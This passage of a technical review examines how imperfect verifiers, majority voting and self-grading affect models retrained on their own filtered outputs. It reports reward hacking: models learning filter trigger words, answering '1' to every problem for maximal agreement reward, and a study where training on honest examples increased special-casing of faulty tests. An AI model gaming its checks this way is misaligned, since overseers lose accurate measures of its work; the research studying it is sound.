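Each round multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by β/(1 − f), so n rounds multiply them by the nth power of that factor. Errors become less common if the filter accepts wrong answers less often than correct ones, and more common if it accepts them more often. The table shows this for a prompt that the model initially gets wrong 20% of the time.

| Wrong answers after round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
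|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2, f = 0.1 (factor 0.22) | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| β = 0.95, f = 0.4 (factor 1.58) | 20% | 28% | 39% | 50% | 61% | 71% |

In the second row, the share of attempts that pass the filter rises from 67% to 85% while accuracy falls from 80% to 29%, so a team that watched only the pass rate would see steady improvement.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same threshold for continuous reinforcement learning with GRPO. They express it through Youden's index, J = 1 − β − f, which is positive exactly when β/(1 − f) is below 1. In their model, J also sets the speed of learning, so training with a filter at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one but reaches the same final accuracy. They tested the threshold by corrupting the rewards of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model as it learned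 to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

Two filters with the same J can behave differently in filtered retraining. With a false-accept rate of β = 0.6 and a false-reject rate of f = 0.1, the odds of a wrong answer are multiplied by 0.67 each round. With β = 0.1 and f = 0.6, J is still 0.3, but the factor is 0.25. False rejects mostly reduce the number of training examples, whereas false accepts put wrong answers into the training set. Results from reinforcement learning also suggest that false accepts do more harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of filter errors, compares two of Rad and colleagues' settings with J = 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, against 20.8 with a clean filter. Slower learning therefore did reduce accuracy within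 a limited training budget.

### Good averages and bad prompts

β and f differ from prompt to prompt, and an average can hide the prompts where errors grow. Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts, and the model starts with 20% wrong answers on each. On 950 of them the filter is good, with β = 0.05 and f = 0.02. On the other 50 it has the rates from the second row of the table. Over the whole set, the filter labels 95% of attempts correctly.

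After five rounds, the overall error rate has fallen from 20% to 3.6%. Almost all the remaining errors are on the 50 bad prompts, where the model is now wrong 71% of the time. The blind-spot rate over the whole set rose from 9.5% at the start to 54% after one round and 95% after five. The filter did not change over these rounds. The rate rose because the loop removed the errors the filter could detect, leaving mostly those it missed.

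Average error rates measured for real filters often look safe by the odds rule. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the filter accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Its factor is 0.336/0.838, or 0.40, so on an average prompt it would still remove errors fairly quickly.

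Some individual prompts are much worse. One checker in the survey accepted any answer that was off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. For that mistake on those prompts, β is 1, so the mistake becomes more common relative to the correct answer as soon as the checker rejects any correct solution. A wrong answer key is worse still, because every correct answer fails (f = 1) and any attempt that matches the faulty key passes. A single round of exact copying would then remove the correct answer completely. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark.

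Hard prompts are a more general concern when a model does the checking. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge solutions to mathematics, knowledge and logic problems without seeing the right answers. The judges recognized correct solutions less often on hard problems, and they missed more of the errors that strong models made. Gupta and Joshi report from this study that f was 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest, while β rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model writing the solutions became stronger. If the two high values occurred together, the factor would be 0.83/0.51, or about 1.6, and wrong answers would spread. Because the values are separate averages, they show that this combination is plausible but not how common it is.

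Mistakes also tend to recur on the same prompts. In another study in the survey, a rule-based checker's failures had a 0.53 correlation across eight attempts at the same prompt, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of this. Taking more samples from such a prompt gives the checker more chances to repeat the same mistake.

### When the blind-spot rate changes during training

The odds rule depends on several simplifying assumptions:

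- The new model copies the accepted attempts exactly, and training on one prompt has no effect on another.
- The training set contains only accepted attempts from the latest round, with no human-written solutions, older data or repaired failures.
- The team draws enough samples for chance not to matter. Exact copying would permanently remove any answer that happened to be missing from the sample.
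- β and f stay the same from round to round.

The last assumption can fail even on one prompt with an unchanging filter, because β is an average over different kinds of wrong answer. Suppose 80% of the model's attempts are correct and the filter accepts 60% of these. Another 19% contain an obvious mistake, which the filter accepts only 2% of the time, and the remaining 1% use a trick that it always accepts. Then β is 0.07 and J is 0.53, so the simple rule predicts that wrong answers will disappear.

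After one round, the error rate has fallen from 20% to 2.8%, but most of the remaining errors use the trick, so β has risen to 0.73. The trick passes the filter more often than a correct answer does, and its odds grow by a factor of 1.67 each round. The error rate climbs to 14% after five rounds and exceeds 50% in the ninth. A team that measured β only at the start, or stopped checking after a successful first round, would miss the reversal.

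Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, where they could check every answer, and built particular mistakes into the filter. They used continuous reinforcement learning for 500 steps, with no separate rounds. With a perfect filter, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

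Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did false rejects that depended on the form of the answer. In an extreme case, the filter rejected every answer in English, which put f close to 1 at the start. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose. The model can still learn despite false rejects of this sort because some correct answers pass.

Predictable false accepts did more harm. When the filter accepted any answer within a certain relative distance of the right one, β rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, and learning stalled. In other runs, the filter accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model usually put it in front of sound reasoning and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text and invent the code's output. Gupta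 and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean filter.

The odds rule doesn't fully explain the "python" result. That filter accepted both correct answers and outputs with the trigger word, so exact copying would have kept the two in constant proportion on each prompt. The collapse likely happened because the trigger works on every prompt, while correct arithmetic has to be worked out each time. Once the model has learned the trigger on problems it can't solve, it also uses the trigger on problems it could have solved.

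The initial blind-spot rate, β, predicted the outcome poorly. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted wrong answers by accepting only those on one side of the correct answer, the initial β fell but the models ended up worse. The one-sided range pushed the answers consistently too high or too low. For the trigger phrases, the outcome depended more on how often the model used them at the start and whether they tended to occur in correct solutions. Rare phrases that accompanied poor solutions usually disappeared.

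A perfect filter at one step in ten prevented most of the stalling, but preventing the collapse took one at every second step. The faults were planted deliberately and the task was simple. A model also has fewer chances to find such a fault in three or four rounds than in 500 steps. Still, the experiments show that two filters with similar average accuracy can lead to very different models.

### Convergence to the filter's own standard

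Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved where a filtered loop ends up for the simple case of linear regression. The data follow y = xᵀθ + noise, where θ is an unknown list of coefficients. The first model estimates θ from a limited set of real data. In each round, the current model generates new pairs (x, y), the filter removes some, and the next model fits the rest.

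The filter has its own estimate, c, of the coefficients, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". It accepts a pair if y is close enough to xᵀc. The filter's bias is the distance between c and θ.

Their first theorem covers one round. The initial estimate contains random error, or *variance*, because the real data set was small. Filtering reduces this error by discarding generated data far from c, but it also biases the estimate toward c. The new model is better if the reduction in variance outweighs this bias and there is enough generated data to keep new sampling noise low.

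A second theorem covers repeated rounds. If θ̂ₖ is the estimate after k rounds, then

average of ‖θ̂ₖ − c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ × (average of ‖θ̂₀ − c‖²) + sampling noise,

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks every round. The noise also vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The model therefore converges to c, whether or not c is correct. A stricter filter makes it converge faster but does not change the destination.

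Early gains can reverse over repeated rounds. For example, suppose a model estimates a coefficient whose true value is 2.0, but the filter pulls the estimate toward 2.2. If the first estimate is 1.5 and each round halves the distance to 2.2, the next four estimates are 1.85, 2.03, 2.11 and 2.16. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.03 in two rounds, then rises toward 0.2. A model that started at 2.05 would get worse from the first round, so a filter that improves a weak model can still harm a stronger one.

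Yi and colleagues describe three outcomes. With an unbiased filter, the model keeps improving until it reaches the truth. With a slightly biased filter, which they consider the most realistic case, it improves at first, then levels off or declines. With a strongly biased filter, it ends up worse than it began.

Simulations matched the theory. With 100 real and 800 generated examples, one round reduced the error when the filter's bias was small and increased it when the bias was large. In runs of 60 rounds, with the sample growing from 100 to 5,500, a biased filter pulled the estimate to the filter's coefficients instead of the true ones.

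They then trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. A separate classifier scored how real each generated image looked, and they kept the top 10% for each digit. With the best filter, the generator reached a Fréchet inception distance of 21.17, where a lower number means a closer match to real images. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without a filter, retraining badly degraded the images, and with weak filters, the results plateaued early or declined.

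The best filter had learned from 60,000 real images, and the generator had seen only 500 of them. The generator was therefore gaining outside information through the filter rather than improving on its own. Some of that information still didn't reach it, partly because the filter rejected unusual-looking digits more often than typical ones.

Yi and colleagues used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarize news articles over 15 rounds. In each round, they kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written references. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while training without a filter produced no clear improvement. This confirms the early gain in a language model but does not test drift toward a wrong standard, because the filter and the final test both measured word overlap with reference summaries.

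The proof also assumes that one true set of coefficients exists and that the model can represent it. With language models, a prompt may have many good answers and no single best distribution over them, so the theorem is more useful for predicting the direction of change than its size.

### Curation and the loss of variety

Many filters favor some acceptable outputs over others as well as rejecting bad ones. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which a person sees K outputs, such as four images, and picks one for the next training set. The chance of picking an output x is proportional to eʳ⁽ˣ⁾, where r(x) is a reward that represents the person's taste.

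When K is very large and the new model copies the selected data exactly, each round multiplies the probability of x by eʳ⁽ˣ⁾ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The odds rule has the same form, with the filter's acceptance probability in place of eʳ⁽ˣ⁾. After t rounds, the result is the same as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the original model, so each further round weakens the penalty.

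Ferbach and colleagues proved that the expected value of eʳ⁽ˣ⁾ rises every round by an amount that depends on how much eʳ⁽ˣ⁾ varies among the outputs. The process stops only when every output has the highest reward the original model could reach. Outputs with lower rewards disappear, including ones a person would have found good.

A correctness filter can have a similar effect through its false rejects. Suppose a model solves a problem equally often by two sound methods, but the answer checker accepts 95% of solutions by the first and 60% by the second because the methods format the answer differently. After five rounds in which the model exactly copies the mix of accepted solutions, the first method accounts for 91% of its solutions. Accuracy hasn't changed, so testing accuracy alone would not detect the second method's decline.

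In an experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 images per round and kept 2,500. When the reward was an image classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes over ten rounds. That reward was meant to favor airplanes, so the result with a second reward, the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, was more worrying. The second reward was not designed to favor any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares of the output became steadily more unequal.

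Mixing in real data limited the drift. When each training set contained two real images for every selected one, the class shares stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the model can move from the real data. The bound holds if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of outputs people choose from. With four images to choose from, that means less than 25%. The experiment stayed stable with selected images making up a third of the training set, which is too large a share for the bound to apply when K is three or more.

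The odds rule gives a rough idea of how much trusted data a bad prompt needs. If trusted correct solutions make up a share m of the training examples for the prompt with β = 0.95 and f = 0.4, the share of wrong answers is multiplied by (1 − m) × 1.58 each round while they are rare. With m = 20%, wrong answers level off at 46% of the model's answers, and with m = 37% or more, they die out. This assumes that the trusted solutions cover that prompt. General-purpose human data would help only as far as the model can apply it there.

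Trusted data is also a less reliable remedy when the selection works against the real goal. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) extended the analysis to loops where some of the people selecting the data have preferences that differ from the intended reward. The expected reward still rises if those preferences correlate positively with the intended reward, but it may fall or oscillate if the correlation is negative. In the negative case, adding real data does not guarantee that it rises.

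Some developers combine a fixed pool of trusted examples with a filter that is hard to pass with superficial changes. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) describes a loop that generates game projects and keeps only those that pass a strict launch test. Its developers avoided using a visual judge as the filter because adding randomly chosen artwork raised its scores. Random artwork will not help a broken game launch, although a dull or badly designed game can still pass the test. Each round, the developers add the accepted projects to 111 trusted ones and restart from the base model.

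### Training on rejected answers

The odds rule describes a loop that trains on accepted answers. If a team trains only on corrections of rejected answers, the accepted mistakes never enter the training set, but nothing corrects them either. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies this arrangement in a *cascade*, a system that saves money by letting a cheap model answer most questions.

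1. The cheap model, or student, answers a batch of questions.
2. A second model acts as the filter. It sees the question and the student's solution, but not the correct answer.
3. The system delivers the accepted answers to users. For the rejected ones, a stronger model, the teacher, writes a replacement.
4. The developers train the student on the teacher's replacements and start again.

Rajput and colleagues write q for the student's error rate, so the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted is qβ. In the small example from the first section, 20 wrong solutions passed the check, which was 2% of all answers.

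They first measured β on GSM8K without any training, with Qwen2.5 models as students and GPT-4o mini as the filter. The filter accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a student with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from a student with 14 billion. The rate levelled off among the largest students, which had up to 32 billion parameters. The increase agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger models make errors that are harder to spot. Stronger students also make fewer mistakes, so the total number of wrong answers that get through may not rise.

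A better filter reduced β but also rejected some correct answers. On difficult problems from the MATH data set, β for a seven-billion-parameter student was 0.42 with GPT-4o mini as the filter and between 0.05 and 0.09 with two stronger models. One of these, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones. In a cascade, every rejection means paying to run the expensive model. Losing those correct answers would matter less to a team that only wants training data.

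Rajput and colleagues trained students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using three different teachers, and every student got worse. Some eventually failed on every question because they stopped producing answers in the required format. Each round restarted from the base model and trained on all the corrections collected so far, so the damage occurred even though weight changes did not carry over between rounds.

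The system's measurements did not show the decline. For the seven-billion-parameter student on GSM8K, the filter's estimate of the error rate in the delivered answers stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. With an untrained student, the true rate stayed near 13%. The filter had already accepted the delivered answers, so using it again to estimate their error rate could not detect the errors it had missed.

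Each training run used only one random seed, so the round-by-round results might differ in another run. The gap between 3% and at least 14% is much harder to attribute to chance. The experiment is weaker evidence about why the student declined. The loop did not train on mistakes the filter had accepted, so those mistakes cannot be the direct cause. Rajput and colleagues attribute the decline to the narrow set of hard problems and the teacher's unfamiliar style.

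They also proposed a limit on how much the loop can reduce errors, even when it works. The student's errors consist of those the filter detects, q(1 − β), and those it accepts, qβ. Training on corrections reduces the first group but does not directly reduce the second. If the teacher's remaining errors become negligible, the error rate of the delivered answers approaches a floor of about q₀β₀, the initial error rate times the initial blind-spot rate. With q₀ = 40% and β₀ = 0.5, about 20% of the delivered answers would still be wrong after any number of rounds.

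The floor can be lower if practice on detected errors also helps with undetected ones. Let γ be the amount by which undetected errors fall for each unit of reduction in the detected ones. The floor is then

q₀β₀ − γ q₀(1 − β₀).

If the developers also train on the accepted answers, including the wrong ones, they reinforce the undetected errors and push the result back up. The derivation assumes that the questions come from a stable distribution and that the filter keeps missing the same kinds of errors. Egashira and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt the second assumption.

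The floor is still theoretical, since no real student improved enough to reach it. Rajput and colleagues checked it in a simulation with a simple ten-class classifier, over eight rounds and 20 random seeds. The initial error rate was 43.8% and β was 0.764, giving a predicted floor of 33.4%. Training on corrections alone brought the delivered error to 24.9%, and adding the accepted answers brought it to 29.6%. With a perfect filter, the delivered error reached zero.

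Some floor was almost certain to appear, because the simulation never trained on errors in the blind spot. The more informative results are that improvement elsewhere reduced those errors considerably, and that training on accepted answers removed about half of that reduction.

The simulation also compared two ways to lower the floor. Using four filters with independent blind spots, and rejecting any answer that at least one of them rejected, reduced β from 0.76 to 0.40 and the delivered error from 25% to 14%. Checking a random 40% of items against the true answers reduced the delivered error only to 22%, because the filter had already judged many of those items correctly. Real filters are unlikely to be so independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

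## When the judge is the model itself or changes with it

The filters in the previous section mostly came from outside the model and kept the same standard in every round. Many tasks have no answer key, test suite or independent judge, so developers sometimes let the model judge its own work. In *majority voting*, the model answers a prompt many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. In *self-scoring*, the model grades its own responses. With either method, retraining the model also changes the filter.

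### Why self-judging can work at first

Majority voting works when correct attempts agree and mistakes scatter. Suppose 40% of attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers. The most common answer in a large sample is then almost always right, so training on it can raise accuracy well above 40%. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, confirmed that before any training, the majority answer was right more often than a single attempt on three sets of competition problems.

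A model that scores its own responses relies on what it has already learned about good ones. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model was a useful judge at the start largely because people had supplied the standard. After training on 3,200 human-written responses, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of response pairs. Adding 1,630 examples of grading, selected to match human rankings, raised this to 78.7%.

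### One prompt with a wrong majority

Now suppose that 60% of the attempts at a problem share one wrong answer and 40% are correct. More votes make the wrong label more likely:

| Attempts in the vote | 5 | 15 | 33 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the wrong answer wins | 68% | 79% | 88% | 98% |

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in majority voting. The first is chance in which answers are sampled, and this error shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows. The second arises when the model's most likely answer is wrong, which more votes cannot correct.

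When a vote among the model's own answers selects a wrong one, filtering keeps that answer and discards the correct one, just as it would with a wrong answer key. If the retrained model copies the filtered data exactly, it stops producing the correct answer after one round.

Reinforcement learning moves in smaller steps, but the feedback is similar. Suppose the wrong answer starts with a 60% share of attempts, each vote uses 15 attempts, and each update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.5. The wrong answer has a 79% chance of winning the first vote. If it wins, its share rises to 69% and its chance of winning the next vote rises to 94%. After a second win, its share is 77% and its chance of winning is 99%. If the correct answer wins the first vote instead, the two answers become equally likely. When the process continues from the 60% starting share, the wrong answer takes over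 in about 89% of runs.

The same process helps on prompts where the correct answer is initially the most common. If each prompt changed independently, accuracy would settle near the share of prompts whose initial majority answer was correct. Hard problems would benefit least because wrong majorities become much more common as difficulty rises (*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

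### What happened when models trained on their own votes

Shafayat and colleagues tested majority voting in reinforcement learning without separate rounds. At each step, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the majority and 0 otherwise. Each step used a new vote, so the labels changed with the model. A comparison model trained on the true answers.

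The early gains were large. On two of the three training sets, the self-trained model's best accuracy on new competition problems matched the comparison model's and was about twice the original model's. On the third set, DAPO, which contained 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the comparison model's final level, then collapsed. Training on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

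The reward jumped as accuracy fell. By step 1,200 on DAPO, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by "1". This earned the maximum reward because all 32 attempts agreed.

Wrong majorities on individual prompts can't fully explain this result, because they would leave the correct majorities in place. Always answering "1" works as a shortcut on every prompt, so it can spread to problems the model could previously solve, as the trigger words did in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

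*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports the same collapse in a smaller Qwen model. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The model answered 1 to every problem, which was correct for about 2.4% of them. The paper's remedy is to leave the answer tokens out of the update, so that the reward doesn't directly make a popular answer more probable.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three other remedies:

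- *Stopping early.* They held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. This kept most of the gain but did not extend it.
- *Fixing the labels.* They took the majority votes once, from the original model, and never updated them. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. The original model's wrong majorities remain in the labels, but they can't grow as the policy changes.
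- *Using easier problems.* They kept the third of DAPO that the original model found easiest, judged either by true accuracy or by the size of the majority. Performance did not collapse in three passes through this data, and it approached that of training on all of DAPO with true answers. The reward soon reached about 0.9, which left little pressure to find a shortcut, but longer training might still have caused a collapse.

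The success with fixed labels suggests that updating the judge contributed to the collapse and added little to the gains. Using fixed labels is also the easiest of the three to apply to multi-round retraining, because a team can store the original model's votes and reuse them in each round.

Some newer methods reject uncertain votes or treat them more cautiously. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if it is far ahead of the alternatives. Wang and colleagues make more cautious updates when the vote is divided, and their method matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons. Such methods reduce errors from sampling luck, but a model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time would pass any test of agreement. Correcting that error takes outside information. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) obtains true answers for selected prompts and reports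 that choosing those prompts well greatly reduces collapse.

### Letting the model grade its own responses

Majority voting needs short answers that a program can compare. Self-scoring also works for open-ended requests, such as writing advice. In Yuan, Pang and colleagues' method, each self-judged round has four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
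3. The same model grades every response three times on a five-point scale, and the program averages the grades.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a DPO pair, and training continues from the current model.

The paper reports three iterations, but the first was SFT on the human-written examples, so the model judged itself in only two. Across the three models, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%, with GPT-4 choosing the winners. The model also became a slightly better judge, as its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, although it received no new grading examples.

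The average response also more than doubled in length. Language-model judges often favour long responses, so part of the gain may come from a bias towards length that the training judge and GPT-4 share. People also preferred the later models, but that test covered only 50 prompts, and the researchers did the evaluating themselves. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two self-judged rounds.

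Later experiments suggest that longer responses don't explain all of the gains, but that the gains run out quickly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model while controlling response length. Responses grew by only about 6%. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 34.9% in three rounds, then to 35.5% in the fourth. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a self-judging Llama 3 model scored 20.3%, 21.8% and 16.9% after successive rounds. That experiment reused the same prompts each round, which the researchers suspect contributed to the drop.

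### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical guarantee for repeated self-rewarding in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. The reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy, log π(y|x), rather than a grade on a scale, so the responses the model is already most likely to produce score highest. Each round samples n pairs of responses and trains the next model to reflect the difference in reward within each pair.

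The theorem concerns the model's *top response*, the one it considers most probable for a given prompt. It bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top response a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds, this share is at most roughly

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

Here κ₀ measures how unsure the starting model was. It is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability that model gave its top response, so a model that gives each top response a 1% chance has κ₀ = 100. The constant c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its top response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top response and the runner-up. The proof assumes that c and γ are above zero and that the model can represent the ideal result of each update.

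The second term in the brackets contains κ₀ and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, it shrinks by a factor of about 3.3 per round. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

Despite the exponential rate, the practical benefit is limited. Since c also covers the starting model, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The second term therefore starts no larger than the first, so removing it completely at most halves the bound. Reducing the bound further requires more samples per round or a model that is more confident throughout.

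The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the top response is correct. In the ideal case, each update raises the probability of every response to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the power is 2 and a prompt has two possible responses, a wrong one at 60% and a correct one at 40%. The wrong response rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, which counts as a success under the theorem. The starting model's level of confidence matters less with each round, but the response it rated most likely still ends up with nearly all the probability.

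This is why the theorem doesn't conflict with the collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. A model that gave one fixed response to every prompt with near certainty would satisfy the bound. The two studies also use different rewards. Fu and colleagues reward the probability of the whole response, whereas majority voting rewards only agreement on the final answer. The collapsed model could therefore write varied nonsense before answering "1". The theorem doesn't cover Yuan, Pang and colleagues' method either, because their model graded its own responses by written criteria and had learned to do so from human rankings.

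### Accepting the same mistake without retraining

A self-judging loop can preserve errors even when the weights never change. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, studied six vision-language models that answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and the reported balanced accuracy implies that they accepted about 81% of their correct ones. If such a judge filtered training data, the odds rule from the previous section would give a factor of almost 0.9, so wrong answers would disappear very slowly even in the ideal case.

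The models were especially lenient toward their own mistakes. Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much. In 79.0% of cases, the second answer repeated the original mistake or was compatible with it.

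Jin and colleagues then ran a five-turn loop. In each turn, the model judged its current answer and used the verdict and explanation as feedback for its next attempt. They did not update the model's weights, so the loop shows how errors persist through feedback in the prompt and is only indirect evidence about retraining. Depending on the data set, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted by the model, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Overall accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

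A stricter check kept false approvals from lowering accuracy. The model first identified a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative. It then examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and kept its original answer only if the observation supported it. In the same loop, the share of initially wrong answers that the model accepted at least once fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. Final accuracy was 41.3%, almost exactly where it had started, and the check used about nine model calls per question.

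### When users' preferences follow the model

Human judges' standards can also change. Users who see a model's output every day may come to prefer its style, and their choices then shape the next training set. Ferbach and colleagues assumed fixed preferences in their analysis of curated data, but Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) allowed preferences to change in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*.

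In their model, a list of numbers w describes what users like, and each output has a matching list of features. An output's reward is higher when its features align with w. Selection and retraining work as in Ferbach and colleagues' loop. Preferences then move a fraction a of the way toward the new model's average output:

new w = (1 − a) × old w + a × (average features of the new model's outputs).

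To see what the second feedback adds, suppose a model writes short answers 55% of the time and long ones 45%, and users begin with no preference. If their tastes stayed fixed, the proportions would never change. Now suppose their preferences move 10% of the way toward the model's output each round, and that they choose among many outputs and respond strongly to small differences in reward. Short answers rise to 70% after five rounds and 95% after eight. User approval rises too, so the model would appear to be improving in satisfaction surveys.

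Wei, Xie and colleagues prove that this kind of lock-in is general when all the training data come from users' selections. Any single output with distinct features can take over completely if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's outputs and the users' preferences, so the final result depends on where the process began.

Adding fixed *reference data*, such as human-made examples, to every training set can remove this dependence. Suppose the reference data in the example contains equal numbers of short and long answers. If it makes up half of each training set, the style that started ahead still settles at about 73%. If it makes up more than about 71%, the model returns to an even split from any mixed starting point. Wei, Xie and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough reference data, the model and its users converge to a single stable outcome from any starting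 point.

The proof requires an impractically large amount of reference data. Even when users have almost no preference between outputs, selected data must make up less than a sixth of the training set. At the strength of preference used in the experiments, the limit is about one part in ten billion. These are worst-case conditions, and the experiments were stable with far less reference data.

Those experiments retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds, with a formula simulating users' preferences. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes grew from about 10% of the images to more than 95%, and cats took over when they initially preferred cats. With 90% real images in each training set, all ten classes stayed close to equal whichever of the two the users initially preferred. However, preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output per round,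 or at most 18% over the run. Most of the takeover would probably have happened with fixed preferences, so the experiments are better evidence for the stabilizing effect of real images than for the effect of changing preferences.

The choice of reference data also matters. Wei, Xie and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the images. When the reference data was spread evenly over all ten classes and made up half of the training set, all four fell short. When it was chosen to protect those four classes, they stayed above 8% even though it made up only a third of the training set. The smaller reference set cost slightly more, at 44,043 units per round against 41,000, because they assumed that images of the protected classes cost more to collect.

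## What filtering by outcome cannot remove

Even a filter that never misjudges an outcome checks only part of what the model learns from. A rollout usually contains reasoning as well as a final answer. If z is the reasoning and a is the answer, then

log π(z, a | x) = log π(z | x) + log π(a | x, z).

An outcome filter checks only the final answer, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes both the answer and the reasoning before it more likely. Any reasoning that ends in a correct answer can therefore enter the training set, including plans to cheat that the model considered and dropped.

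The filter still affects the reasoning indirectly, because some kinds of reasoning lead to rejected answers more often than others. Suppose a model considers cheating in 10% of its attempts and cheats in 45% of those. A perfect filter removes every attempt that cheats. Of the attempts that remain, 5.8% contain reasoning about cheating, which is only about two fifths lower than before. The share can also rise sharply if the team collects the attempts under one prompt and trains on them under another.

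### Honest answers that increased cheating

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, built a training set with no reward hacking, but the model they trained on it still hacked more. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and simple programming problems.

1. Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails that test, so the model can pass them all only by writing a special case for the faulty one. The researchers counted this as a hack.
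2. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing. Under this prompt, it hacked 28% of the time.
3. The researchers drew ten responses per problem, selected honest ones and used a judge model to remove any remaining hacks. They then looked for hacks by hand and removed two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
4. They deleted the system prompt from the examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the rest.

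On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. A second model, trained on the same responses with the system prompt left in place, hacked less often than the original, so the increase came from changing the prompt.

The reasoning in the 146 examples suggests why. Half of them mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one example, the task was to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers. The reasoning identified the faulty test and included the idea of adding a condition to get around it, but the final function was correct.

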